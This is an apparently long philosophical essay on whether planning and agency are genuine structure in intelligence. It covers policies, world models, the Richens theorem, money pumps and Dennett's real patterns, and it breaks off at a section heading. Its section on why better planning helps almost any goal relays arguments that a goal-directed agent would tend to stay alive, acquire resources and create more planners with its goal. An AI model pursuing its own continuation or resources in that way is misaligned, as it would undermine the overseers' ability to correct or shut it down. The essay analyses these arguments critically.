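# Planning and Agency: Real Structure in Intelligent Behaviour or a Simplifying Description

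## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

People use the concepts of planning and agency to explain intelligent behaviour. To call something an agent is to treat it as choosing actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. To say that it plans is to say, roughly, that it works out where its possible actions would lead and chooses among them on that basis. People explain one another's everyday behaviour this way, for example by saying that someone left early because she wanted to catch the train and thought the road was closed. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology. Economists, biologists and AI researchers use more formal versions.

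People disagree about what such explanations rest on. Goals and plans may be real, perhaps quite simple, structure inside a person, an animal or a machine, and may be what makes intelligent behaviour possible. Or talk of them may be shorthand for something much messier, as "the market is nervous" is shorthand for many separate trades. The answer affects how far anyone can trust predictions like "it wants X, so it will do Y", particularly in circumstances nobody has yet observed.

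### A traveller with two routes

Two travellers walk to the station every morning. One plans the route and the other acts from habit. Both take the short route, which takes 20 minutes, rather than the long one, which takes 30, so they behave identically until the council closes the short route. The planner, who knows of the closure, recomputes and takes the long route, while the other sets off as usual and walks to the barrier.

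Catching the train is the goal, the outcome that the traveller's choices serve. The walk is an action, and philosophers have a fairly settled starting point for explaining action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and traces the standard view of action to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who explained action in terms of intention. If the traveller's footsteps set a neighbour's dog barking, rousing the dog is the traveller's action only because the same event is intentional under another description, "walking to the station". The standard theory adds that an action is intentional when the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. Its defenders do not require conscious deliberation, and they point out that habits usually serve longer-term intentions. The traveller who walks out of habit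 is still going to the station to catch a train, so both travellers are agents on this account, though only one of them plans.

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) adopts a definition from earlier work on language models, in which a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to one where the goal conditions hold. "Cross the bridge, follow the river, turn left at the mill" is a plan. A policy is broader because it specifies what a system does in each situation, including situations that never come up. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) writes a policy as $\pi: S \to p(A)$, a mapping from states to probabilities over actions, so the choice of action in a given state can be random.

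It helps to add a third traveller, who carries a card reading "if the short route is closed, take the long one".

| Situation known to the traveller | Creature of habit | Traveller with the card | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes open | Short route | Short route | Short route |
| Short route closed | Short route, to the barrier | Long route | Long route |
| Both closed, bus running | Short route, to the barrier | Long route, to a second barrier | Bus |

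Each column is part of a policy. The planner and the traveller with the card have the same policy in the first two rows but produce it by different means, and a card with enough lines would match the planner in every situation its writer had thought of. *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), a study of how agents interact with their environments, states that a policy is a model of what an agent does in each state and leaves open the process that produces the behaviour. Much of the argument about planning concerns the difference between a policy and the process behind it.

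The planner also needs a world model, an internal representation that a system uses to predict the results of an action. In the traveller's case it is a mental map with walking times. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) separates the world model from the planner: the model describes how things would change, and the planner uses those predictions to choose. Either can exist alone. For example, a program that generates video predicts what happens next but chooses nothing. The separation also helps to locate mistakes. A traveller who misses the train may have had an out-of-date map, or may have searched a good map badly.

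### Planning in the narrow sense

In the narrow sense, planning means choosing actions by predicting and comparing the consequences of alternatives with a world model. The usual ideal version is

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{o} P(o \mid s, a)\, U(o)$$

Here $s$ is the present situation, $A$ is the set of available actions, $a$ is any one of them, and $o$ is a possible outcome. $P(o \mid s, a)$ is the probability, according to the world model, that outcome $o$ follows if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The utility function $U(o)$ assigns each outcome a number, which is higher for more preferred outcomes. The sum is the expected value of an action, and $\arg\max$ selects the action with the largest expected value, called $a^{*}$.

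Suppose the planner has heard only a rumour of the closure and gives it probability $p$. The barrier stands ten minutes along the short route, so anyone who meets it walks ten minutes out, ten back and then 30 on the long route, 50 in all. If utility is minus the number of minutes spent walking, the short route takes an expected $20(1-p) + 50p$, or $20 + 30p$, minutes, while the long one always takes 30. The planner should switch to the long route once $p$ exceeds one third. Now suppose that the train leaves in 35 minutes and the traveller cares only about catching it, so that $U$ is 1 for catching it and 0 for missing it. The long route then has an expected utility of 1 and the short route $1-p$, so the long route is better for any $p$ above zero. The map and the beliefs are the same in both cases, but when $p$ is between zero and one third, the change of goal changes the best route.

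Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use a very similar case to illustrate their definition of an agent. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can step left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Stepping right gives it a 70 per cent chance of the cheese, and stepping left 30 per cent. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only a tenth of the time, and the mouse learns of this, it should step left instead. On their definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water very well, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

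Adaptation can also come from learning, without any comparison of imagined futures. The creature of habit does not adapt on the morning of the closure, but after a week of barriers its habit will probably have changed. Kenton and colleagues allow that their mouse might come to know about the cheese through repeated trials. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* makes a similar distinction between planning methods, which simulate forward from the current state, and learning methods without a model, which act step by step and store a general solution. Many systems do both. AlphaZero, the game-playing program from Google DeepMind, starts with the rules of the game as its model and learns the stored solution by playing.

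Some writers use "planning" more widely. The essay *P₂B* (short for "Plan to P₂B Better") starts from the narrow definition, and its central example is an algorithm that imagines the consequences of each action and picks the best. But it also counts a bag of heuristics as planning if the results are similar enough, and it includes carrying out the plan. The essay concedes that some readers will find its claims trivial under such a broad definition, but defends the breadth as a useful frame. The wide sense is awkward for deciding whether planning explains intelligence, because it would make the traveller with a long enough card a planner by definition, and people disagree partly about whether intelligent systems contain a planner or only a very good card.

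### Agency and planning come apart

A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. It keeps the room near 20 degrees when someone opens a window, without predicting anything or comparing alternatives. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) classifies it as a memoryless policy, one that maps the present reading directly to an action.

Whether regulation of this sort amounts to agency depends on the definition. Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing the heater with a device that cools. The installed thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room, so by their test it is not an agent. The thermostat together with its designers is one, because designers who knew of the change would have built it differently. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* excludes the thermostat for a similar reason. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and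 AI*, avoid a single threshold and profile each system across seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A sponge larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, yet it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place to settle on the reef, and they see little reason not to call it an agent. The larva is probably a better example of agency without planning than the thermostat, since fewer people will dispute it.

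A system can change its route without planning. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) describes the slime mould *Physarum*, a single cell without a brain, which finds the shortest path through a maze to food. When researchers cut that path, it soon finds the second-best. It does this by sending tubes of protoplasm down all the available paths and withdrawing from the ones that fail. A planner compares routes before taking any of them, while the slime mould has to try them, so a record of only the route each ended up using would not reveal the difference.

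The opposite case is planning without agency. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in a 2012 critique, reproduced in the post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, that Google Maps is a tool and not an agent. As he understood it, the program considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. It does not try to get the user to the destination, and it does nothing if the user ignores the recommendation. Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions that both begin with "calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data". The tool then reports the result to a user, while the agent carries out the action.

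Planning and agency are still not far apart. If someone connects the route-finder's output to a car's steering, the same calculation now guides the car towards a destination. The calculation supplies the planning in both cases, and most of what people mean by agency comes from how the rest of the system uses it.

### Reducible, real and explanatorily primitive

Someone who asks "Is there really such a thing as planning?" may want to know whether planning can be reduced to simpler things, whether it is real, or whether it is the best place to start when explaining intelligence. People often confuse these questions, usually by assuming that when science breaks something down into parts, it shows that the thing isn't real.

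Temperature is the standard counterexample to the idea that reducing something shows it isn't real. Anderson's *The Reduction of Theories*, a set of slides on the philosopher Ernest Nagel, gives as a textbook case the reduction of temperature in thermodynamics to the mean kinetic energy of particles in statistical mechanics. The linking formula is $\bar{u} = \tfrac{3}{2}kT$, where $\bar{u}$ is that mean energy, $T$ the absolute temperature and $k$ a constant of nature. Nobody concludes from this that temperature is imaginary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, reductionists are usually realists about what they reduce. On their view, if thoughts reduce to brain states, and brain states are real, then thoughts are real too. By contrast, when the oxygen theory replaced the theory of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things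 gave off, the word "phlogiston" turned out to refer to nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have used "reduction" for both identification and elimination, which must explain some of the confusion.

Even the good case has difficulties. Kuipers (1982), in *The Reduction of Phenomenological to Kinetic Thermostatics*, observes that the formula would equally allow a reduction in the other direction, and that critics want such a link to state an identity, not just a correspondence. Likewise, a reliable correlation between a person's goal and some pattern of brain activity would not by itself show that the goal is that pattern. Non-reductive physicalists hold a respectable position on which mental kinds are real but do not reduce at all. They believe that every particular thought is a physical event, but that the categories of psychology do not match those of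 physics.

An explanatory primitive is a concept that a theory uses to explain other things but does not break down further. Which concepts are primitive depends on the theory. A heating engineer starts from temperature, while a physicist deriving the behaviour of a gas starts from molecules. Agent-causal theorists treat agency as primitive. They hold that a person has a power to cause actions, and that no account in terms of desires and beliefs can capture this power. Critics object that these theories do not explain what an agent's control consists in. The standard theory instead reduces the agent's part in an action to the causal role of desires, beliefs and intentions, which most of its supporters take to be real.

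So a person can consistently believe that goals exist, that they reduce to something simpler, and that an explanation of intelligence should start with something else, such as learned habits. Chai and Railton call agency a core element of how AI systems can become more intelligent, but they divide it into seven capacities, so it is central to their account without being primitive.

### Four positions

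- Planning towards goals is the simple core of intelligence, on a view close to that of *P₂B*, which treats planning as essential to the kind of goal-directed intelligence likely to have large effects. Heuristics belong to the same picture because they approximate the full calculation at lower cost.

- Goals and beliefs are real patterns in behaviour, according to the philosopher Daniel Dennett: regularities that allow a description of the data shorter than listing them item by item. An observer finds them by taking the intentional stance, Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

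- Agency belongs to the description rather than the system, as Hallgren holds in treating talk of agents as a form of compression that modellers choose for its predictive power. Others who take this line say that a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, the set of choices about its boundary, its causal variables and the standards for goal pursuit and adaptation by which someone judges it.

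- Plans guide and explain action without producing it, in the view of the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. People work out what to do moment by moment from their circumstances, which she calls situated action, and a plan is one of several resources they use along the way.

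## The case that planning and agency are the simple core of intelligence

Those who put planning at the core of intelligence hold that this one short procedure accounts for most of what makes behaviour intelligent. This goes further than saying that people sometimes plan, which hardly anyone doubts. Their case draws on psychology, the theory of rational choice and, since 2025, a theorem about competent agents.

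### Goals and plans as units of explanation

For much of the early twentieth century, American experimental psychologists explained behaviour by links between stimulus and response. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed that the basic unit of behaviour was instead a feedback loop, which they called TOTE, for "test, operate, test, exit". Someone hammering in a nail tests whether its head is flush with the wood, strikes it if not, tests again, and stops when it is. Each strike is a smaller loop of raising and lowering the hammer. They used "plan" to mean a hierarchy of such loops that controls the order in which a person does things, much as a program controls a computer.

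Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, working with the programmer Cliff Shaw, wrote programs of this kind. Their General Problem Solver, from the late 1950s, starts with descriptions of the present situation and the goal, and a list of operations. It finds a difference between the two descriptions and looks for an operation that reduces it. If it cannot yet apply that operation, it sets a new goal of making that possible. Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a parent taking a son to nursery school. A car would cover the distance, but it needs a new battery. Getting a battery becomes the next goal, and the parent telephones a garage. Newell and Simon also asked people to think aloud while solving logic problems, compared the transcripts with the program's steps, and took the resemblance as evidence that people work in a similar way.

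The programmers, though, had already decided which features of the situation mattered and which operations reduced which differences, and a sceptic can say that most of the intelligence lies in those decisions. Language models weaken this objection. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes software that compares the observed state of a computer cluster with the desired one and applies a correction that a developer wrote in advance, which is close to a TOTE loop. An agent built on a language model can instead take a goal in ordinary English and work out a course of action for tools and surroundings that nobody has modelled for it. Foster concludes that computer scientists should treat the pursuit of goals as a basic abstraction, alongside the process and the file. His claim is about engineering, and he grants that every such abstraction has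 blind spots. Goals may be the right way to describe these systems from outside even if the network that writes the plan works nothing like Newell and Simon's program.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello explains other mental capacities in terms of agency. In *Agency and Intentionality* (2025) he starts from the fact that evolution cannot prepare an organism for every contingency. Some organisms have therefore evolved to work as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor how well the action is going. In *The Evolution of Agency* he sorts the ancestors of humans by the kind of agency they had: early vertebrates were goal-directed agents, early mammals were intentional agents, early apes were rational agents, and early humans shared their agency with one another. Tomasello (2024) treats executive function and metacognition as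 parts of the control system, with executive function regulating attention and action, and metacognition regulating executive function. In *Agency and Cognitive Development* (2024) he argues that what children can learn at a given age is limited because their architecture for making decisions is still maturing.

An organism that has to cope with the unforeseen could also learn by trial and error, like the traveller whose habit changes after a week of barriers. Tomasello's defenders can fairly reply that a gazelle would not survive enough encounters with lions to learn this way. Simplicity is a harder problem for anyone using his work as evidence of a simple core. Feedback control is simple, but even a thermostat has it. On his account, an early ape differs from an early vertebrate in its regulatory architecture, and that architecture may provide most of the explanation.

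### Why better planning helps with almost any goal

The essay *P₂B* explains why any system that plans would tend to plan better. A planner that cannot reach its goal in one obvious step has to leave the rest to someone, usually its own future self. Making that future self better informed or equipped therefore helps with nearly any goal. In the essay's smallest example, a person walking through a building looks up from a phone to find the door. A second later, the person knows where the handle is and can choose when to reach for it.

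Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had earlier listed things that would help an agent achieve almost any goal, such as staying alive, acquiring resources and improving its own reasoning. *P₂B* reduces the list to one item, bringing about more or better planners with the same goal. Staying alive preserves a planner with that goal, and money gives it more actions to choose from. On this account, planning also corrects itself, since a planner with a poor map can plan to get a better one.

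The traveller with two routes shows why the goal hardly matters. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the council has closed the short route, and the planner can look this up before leaving. Without looking, she takes the short route, which averages 27.5 minutes against 30 for the long one. If she looks, she takes whichever route is quicker that day and averages 22.5 minutes, so the information saves her five. Now give her the opposite goal of walking for as long as possible. Without looking, she takes the long route and walks for 30 minutes. If she looks, she takes the long route when the short one is open, and on the other days she walks to the barrier and back first, for 50 minutes in all. Her average is 35 minutes, and the information is again worth five. In general,

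$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a} U(a,w)\right] \;\geq\; \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\left[U(a,w)\right]$$

where $w$ is the true state of the world. The left side is the expected utility of someone who learns $w$ before choosing an action $a$, and the right side is that of someone who has to choose first. The inequality holds for every utility function, because a person who learns $w$ can always ignore it.

Gathering information and thinking usually use resources, and a planner that only improved its planning would never achieve its goal. *P₂B* therefore adds that a planner should act directly on its goal whenever it sees an obvious way to do so. Critics have raised two stronger objections. The first is that resources could be called fundamental instead, since better planning is useful because it lets a planner use its resources. The second concerns a policy stored as a complete table of what to do in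 every situation. Such a table could be optimal, and would then tend to keep the agent using it alive and well supplied, yet it has no planning to improve. A defender of the essay replied that a table that behaves like a planner counts as one. This reply saves the thesis, but only by relying on the broad definition of planning that made the thesis look trivial.

The surviving claim is conditional and seems to me hard to dispute: if a system has a goal and some ability to plan, it will usually do better by planning better.

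### Consistent preferences and the money pump

None of this explains why a capable system should have a goal in the first place. Coherence arguments try to supply a reason from consistency alone. They usually start from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s about choices between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Write $X \succsim Y$ when an agent likes lottery $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $X \succ Y$ when it strictly prefers $X$. The theorem has four axioms:

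- Completeness: for any $X$ and $Y$, either $X \succsim Y$ or $Y \succsim X$, or both.
- Transitivity: if $X \succsim Y$ and $Y \succsim Z$, then $X \succsim Z$.
- Independence: if $X \succ Y$, then mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportion keeps the order, so that $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$ for any $p$ between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if $X \succ Y \succ Z$, then some gamble between $X$ and $Z$ is better than $Y$ for certain, and some other gamble between them is worse.

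An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function $U$ exists such that $X \succsim Y$ if and only if $\mathbb{E}[U(X)] \geq \mathbb{E}[U(Y)]$. Such an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

The money pump is meant to show that an agent that breaks the axioms can be made to lose money. Suppose someone prefers a weekend in Amsterdam to one in Brussels, Brussels to Cologne, and Cologne to Amsterdam. She holds a ticket to Cologne and will pay £1 to swap any ticket for one she prefers. A dealer charges her £1 to swap Cologne for Brussels, £1 to swap Brussels for Amsterdam, and £1 to swap Amsterdam for Cologne. She now has the ticket she started with and is £3 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades until her money runs out. No utility function fits her preferences, because Amsterdam would need a higher utility than itself. Capable agents,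 the argument goes, will avoid losing money this way, so they will look like maximisers of expected utility.

She might foresee the dealer's plan and refuse the first trade. *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty, 2013) presents a more elaborate series of deals meant to avoid this problem. *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic* (Levy, 2014) examines another redesigned money pump and finds that versions of the old objections still apply to it. Most people will probably still think that something is wrong with cyclic preferences, whether or not a dealer can profit from them.

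In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks a different part of the argument, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem's assumption that preferences are complete. Completeness allows someone to be indifferent between two options, but it rules out what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may be unable to rank them, even if a dollar is added to the egg. She could still pick one if she had to, so being able to choose between any two things does not show that a person's preferences are complete.

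Gaps in preferences allow a different money pump, which Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose the owner of the egg also has $100. She has no preference between the album and the egg with the $100, and none between the album and the egg alone. She might swap the egg and the $100 for the album, and then swap the album for the egg, which leaves her with the egg but $100 poorer. Her preferences permit both trades but require neither. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the $100, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This refusal doesn't go against her preferences, because she does not prefer the egg to the album. He shows that the policy works against every money pump for completeness if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what trades are coming, and she can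 reason backwards from them. He also points out that the best recent money pumps for the other three axioms, in a 2022 book by Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness.

Some critics asked how adopting this policy differs from coming to prefer the album to the egg. It differs because the policy depends on history, so an owner who never had the $100 could still go either way. Another critic proposed a weaker theorem to replace the lost one, on which an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences behaves as if it had picked a utility function at random at the start and then kept to it. In the example, one function ranks the egg with the $100 above the album, so the owner makes no trade, and the other ranks the album first, so she trades once and stops. She doesn't end up with the egg alone in either case. What is left of the coherence argument seems to support consistency within a series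 of choices, but not a single goal that the agent brings to every series. Even the full theorem would only have shown that an agent can be described as a maximiser, and almost any behaviour can be described as maximising something.

### A world model in every competent agent

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. This counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that agents don't need such a model, because the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour can come from direct loops between perception and action. "World model" has several meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes, and some writers apply the term to video generators. Richens and colleagues mean an approximation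 to the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and can see which state it is in. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. Each sub-goal is to be met now, at the next step or eventually. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest achievable probability. They assume nothing about how the agent was built or whether its preferences are rational.

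The proof recovers the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it pursues. For example, the mouse on the ice from the previous section lands on the right-hand square three times in four when it steps right from the middle. An observer who does not know how slippery the ice is can set it the task of stepping right from the middle ten times, with a choice of two targets. The mouse can either begin the exercise with a step left and land on the right at most $r$ times, or begin with a step right and land there more than $r$ times. Its first step therefore shows which target it is pursuing. With $r = 7$, the chance of more than seven successes is about 0.53, so a perfectly competent mouse begins with a step right. With $r = 8$, the chance of more than eight is only 0.24, so it begins with a step left. The observer can infer from this switch that the true probability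 lies between about 0.74 and 0.84. More repetitions narrow the range, and the observer can repeat the exercise for every state and action.

For imperfect agents, Richens and colleagues bound the error of the estimate $\hat{P}$ by

$$\left|\hat{P}(s'\mid s,a) - P(s'\mid s,a)\right| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl(1-P(s'\mid s,a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P = 0.75$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.065 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error bound falls to 0.02 at depth 9,001. Even a fairly bad agent must therefore know its environment well if it can pursue very long goals. The paper also reports an experiment with agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average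 error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The result does not extend to agents that are optimal only for immediate goals. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices do not determine the transition probabilities, because it can identify the best action without calculating how much better that action is than the others. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and agents that see only part of their environment.

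The theorem does not show that the agent plans with this model, as Richens and colleagues explicitly say. The observer recovers the model from the agent's policy, not from the process behind it. A traveller could carry a card that gave the right line to take for every goal and every situation. This traveller would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could reconstruct the map from the card, even if the traveller had never consulted a map or compared two routes. So the theorem counts against Brooks if he meant that an agent could be general without learning how its world works, but not against the view that the agent acts without planning.

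A defender of planning can reply that no real system could carry such a card. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals of depth $n$ grows doubly exponentially with $n$, so a separate entry for each would soon exceed what any brain or computer could store. Something much more compact has to generate the answers, and a model combined with a search through it is an obvious candidate. This is a good plausibility argument but not a proof, because learned shortcuts can also be compact, and nobody has shown that the most efficient system would keep its model separate from the procedure that chooses. To settle the question for a particular brain or network, we have to look inside it.

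### Whether to expect a clean theory

All these arguments rest on an expectation that intelligence has a simple theory. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this expectation realism about rationality, and he doubts it. He thinks intelligence is more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it, but biologists cannot do the same for fitness, because an organism's fitness depends on practically everything about its body, genes and surroundings. The available examples of intelligence, in humans, animals and neural networks, are all messy, and most human reasoning consists of linking vague concepts and recognising patterns, which nobody knows how to formalise. Ngo later argued more carefully that some concepts work well in ordinary cases but stop making sense at the extreme. One organism can be fitter than another, for example,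 but "perfect fitness" means nothing, and the same may be true of perfect rationality.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, replied that Ngo was looking for simplicity in the wrong place. There is a fairly simple physics of planets, which limits the shapes continents can take, even though nobody expects a short equation for the coastline of Africa. She compared the human brain to Africa, as one arbitrary case full of accidents, whereas a theory of intelligence would cover all possible minds. She also argued that rationality is in a sense more fundamental than physics, since it includes the rules by which people arrive at physical theories. As for fitness, biologists define it well enough as an expected number of descendants and build useful mathematics on it.

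Ngo answered that a biologist could learn from this definition what to measure but not how an organism survives, just as a score on a broad set of tasks would measure intelligence without explaining it. He said mathematical models of evolution are true but do not help anyone build a better bird. Kosoy thought the comparison misleading, because birds already exist, while engineers who start from scratch need theory. Her best example was cryptography, which might have looked hopelessly messy in the 1960s and now rests on a few well-studied conjectures. Another participant pointed out that the faster methods for multiplying matrices are far more complicated than the slow one students learn, so better algorithms for intelligence may be more complicated too. Kosoy allowed for this but said there should still be a theory of what intelligence is and how it depends on the resources available.

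Kosoy's position is easier to defend than the claim that planning is the simple core of intelligence, because it claims less. She compared the theory she expects to complexity theory, which shows programmers how hard a problem is without giving them the best way to solve it, and she accepted that nobody could predict exactly what an agent will do without in effect running it. Such a theory could be simple and true even if every actual mind were a messy collection of shortcuts. Newell and Simon wanted to go further and describe the steps a person takes to solve a problem, and Kosoy's argument gives no particular reason to expect those steps to be simple.

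## The case that goals and beliefs are real patterns in behaviour

On Daniel Dennett's account, a mind could have real goals and beliefs even if it were as messy inside as Ngo supposes. Dennett takes a goal to be a regularity in a system's behaviour. An observer who spots the regularity can predict what the system will do with far less effort than one who tracks its parts.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

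Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player would use the laws of physics to trace the machine's electrical state until it printed a move. This would work in principle, but nobody could keep track of so many variables. From the design stance, the player would ignore the physics and follow the program's instructions, assuming that every part does its job. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for their own designers to do this. The player can still take the intentional stance by assuming that the machine wants to win, knows the position and will choose the most rational move, and then working out which move that is.

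Predictions that are easier to make are also riskier. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett points out that almost anyone can glance at an alarm clock and tell when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This design-stance prediction fails if the clock is broken, and predicting what the clock will do when full of liquid helium requires physics. Predictions from the intentional stance can also fail because the system may be badly designed and do something stupid.

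To predict what a person or animal will do, an observer attributes to it the beliefs it ought to have, given what it has been exposed to, and the desires it ought to have, starting with food, comfort and survival. The observer then expects it to do whatever would best serve those desires if those beliefs were true. For example, a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go for the cheese. Often the method only narrows the options, as in a typical chess position, where it leaves perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves.

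In 1971 Dennett claimed only that people can predict a chess computer by ascribing beliefs to it, whether or not it really has them. By 1981 he held that any system whose behaviour this method, the intentional stance, predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. One objection is that the method works on anything. It predicts that a lectern will stay put, if we say the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett replies that everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance gives predictions that nobody could get in practice by other means.

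Kenton and colleagues would not count the installed thermostat as an agent, but Dennett accepts it as the most minimal case. Its few "beliefs" are hardly about heat, because the same mechanism would regulate the water level in a tank if someone connected it to different sensors. If an engineer gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop for fuel, it would suit fewer and fewer other jobs, until its internal states could hardly be about anything except the warmth of this room. Dennett sees no point in this process at which real belief suddenly begins.

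### The bars in the noise

The lectern example shows that a regularity must be useful before anyone should call it a belief. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) looks for a precise test, starting with simple pictures. Each picture, or frame, has ten rows of 90 dots. A program prints ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along each row, which produces five black bars. It then adds random noise. Dennett made six frames with different amounts of noise. One is almost clean, and the bars are still easy to see in two frames with 25 per cent noise, but in the noisiest frame nobody could tell that there had been bars.

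Suppose someone has to send a frame to a friend, who must reproduce it exactly. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. The cleanest frame can be sent in a much shorter message, such as "ten black, ten white and so on, except for dots 57, 88" and the few other exceptions. Dennett says a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. He adapted this test from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself.

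The noisiest frame fails the test because describing its exceptions takes as many bits as listing its dots. The program that printed it began with perfect bars, but Dennett takes seriously the idea that an indiscernible pattern is a contradiction in terms. On that view, whether a pattern exists depends on the data, not on how they were produced. A sender also cannot avoid the test by naming the frames A to F and transmitting one letter, because a general system would need a name for every possible frame. With 900 dots, there are so many possible frames that the names would be 900 bits long.

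It is possible to say how much the bars save. If each dot independently has the wrong colour with probability $q$, the best code for the exceptions needs on average

$$900 \times \bigl[-q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)\bigr]$$

bits, plus a few more to describe the bars. This comes to about 73 bits when $q$ is 0.01, 730 when it is 0.25 and the full 900 when it is 0.5. So even when a quarter of the dots are wrong and the bars still leap out at the eye, an exact description saves less than a fifth. Most of the message describes noise that hardly anyone wants. Dennett observes that people often care only that a frame contains bars with 25 per cent noise, or simply that it contains bars, and either message is very short.

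Whether people notice a pattern depends on their eyes, interests and training. If someone converted one of the noisier frames into hexadecimal digits, people would not see the bars, although the pattern would still be there. The philosopher John Haugeland complained that Dennett sometimes defined a pattern as something an observer can recognise and sometimes as something independent of observers. Dennett (1993) answered in *Back from the Drawing Board* that some observer could in principle recognise any series that is not random, even if that observer had to be the whole universe. This makes patterns objective, but saying that such an observer could recognise them adds little to the mathematical definition.

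### Counting the bits

Chaitin's measure has a practical drawback, which is that no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest description. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, therefore uses total description length:

$$\mathrm{TDL}(M) = L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

$L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to state a model $M$, and $L(D \mid M)$ is the number needed to recover the data $D$ from it. The best model has the lowest total. A very simple model takes few bits to state but may need many more to correct its errors, while the reverse is true of a very detailed one.

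Gładziejewski's example is the 16-bit string 0110111001101110. To simplify the arithmetic, he does not count the bits needed for the instruction to repeat something, and he adds one bit for each wrong digit. He compares the first three models in this table. The fourth is better than any of them, since the string is 01101110 written twice.

| Model | $L(M)$ | Wrong digits | Total at 1 bit per error | Total at 4 bits per error |
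|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 eight times | 2 | 10 | 12 | 42 |
| Repeat 01101111 twice | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Copy the string | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Repeat 01101110 twice | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Repeat 1 sixteen times | 1 | 6 | 7 | 25 |

The last row shows that one bit per error is too few. At that rate, sixteen 1s in a row would take only 7 bits, fewer than the exact description. But the receiver also has to know which digits to correct, and picking out one position in 16 takes 4 bits. Once those bits are counted, the exact repetition is easily the shortest description, and the two crudest models take more bits than copying the string.

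The same test applies to goals. "She wants to catch the train" is a short model of a traveller's mornings, and it can replace a much longer record of what she does if she nearly always behaves accordingly. If an observer has to keep adding exceptions for the days when she went to the park instead, the model is no longer shorter than the record, and the observer no longer has that reason to say she has the goal.

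### A chess player made of cells

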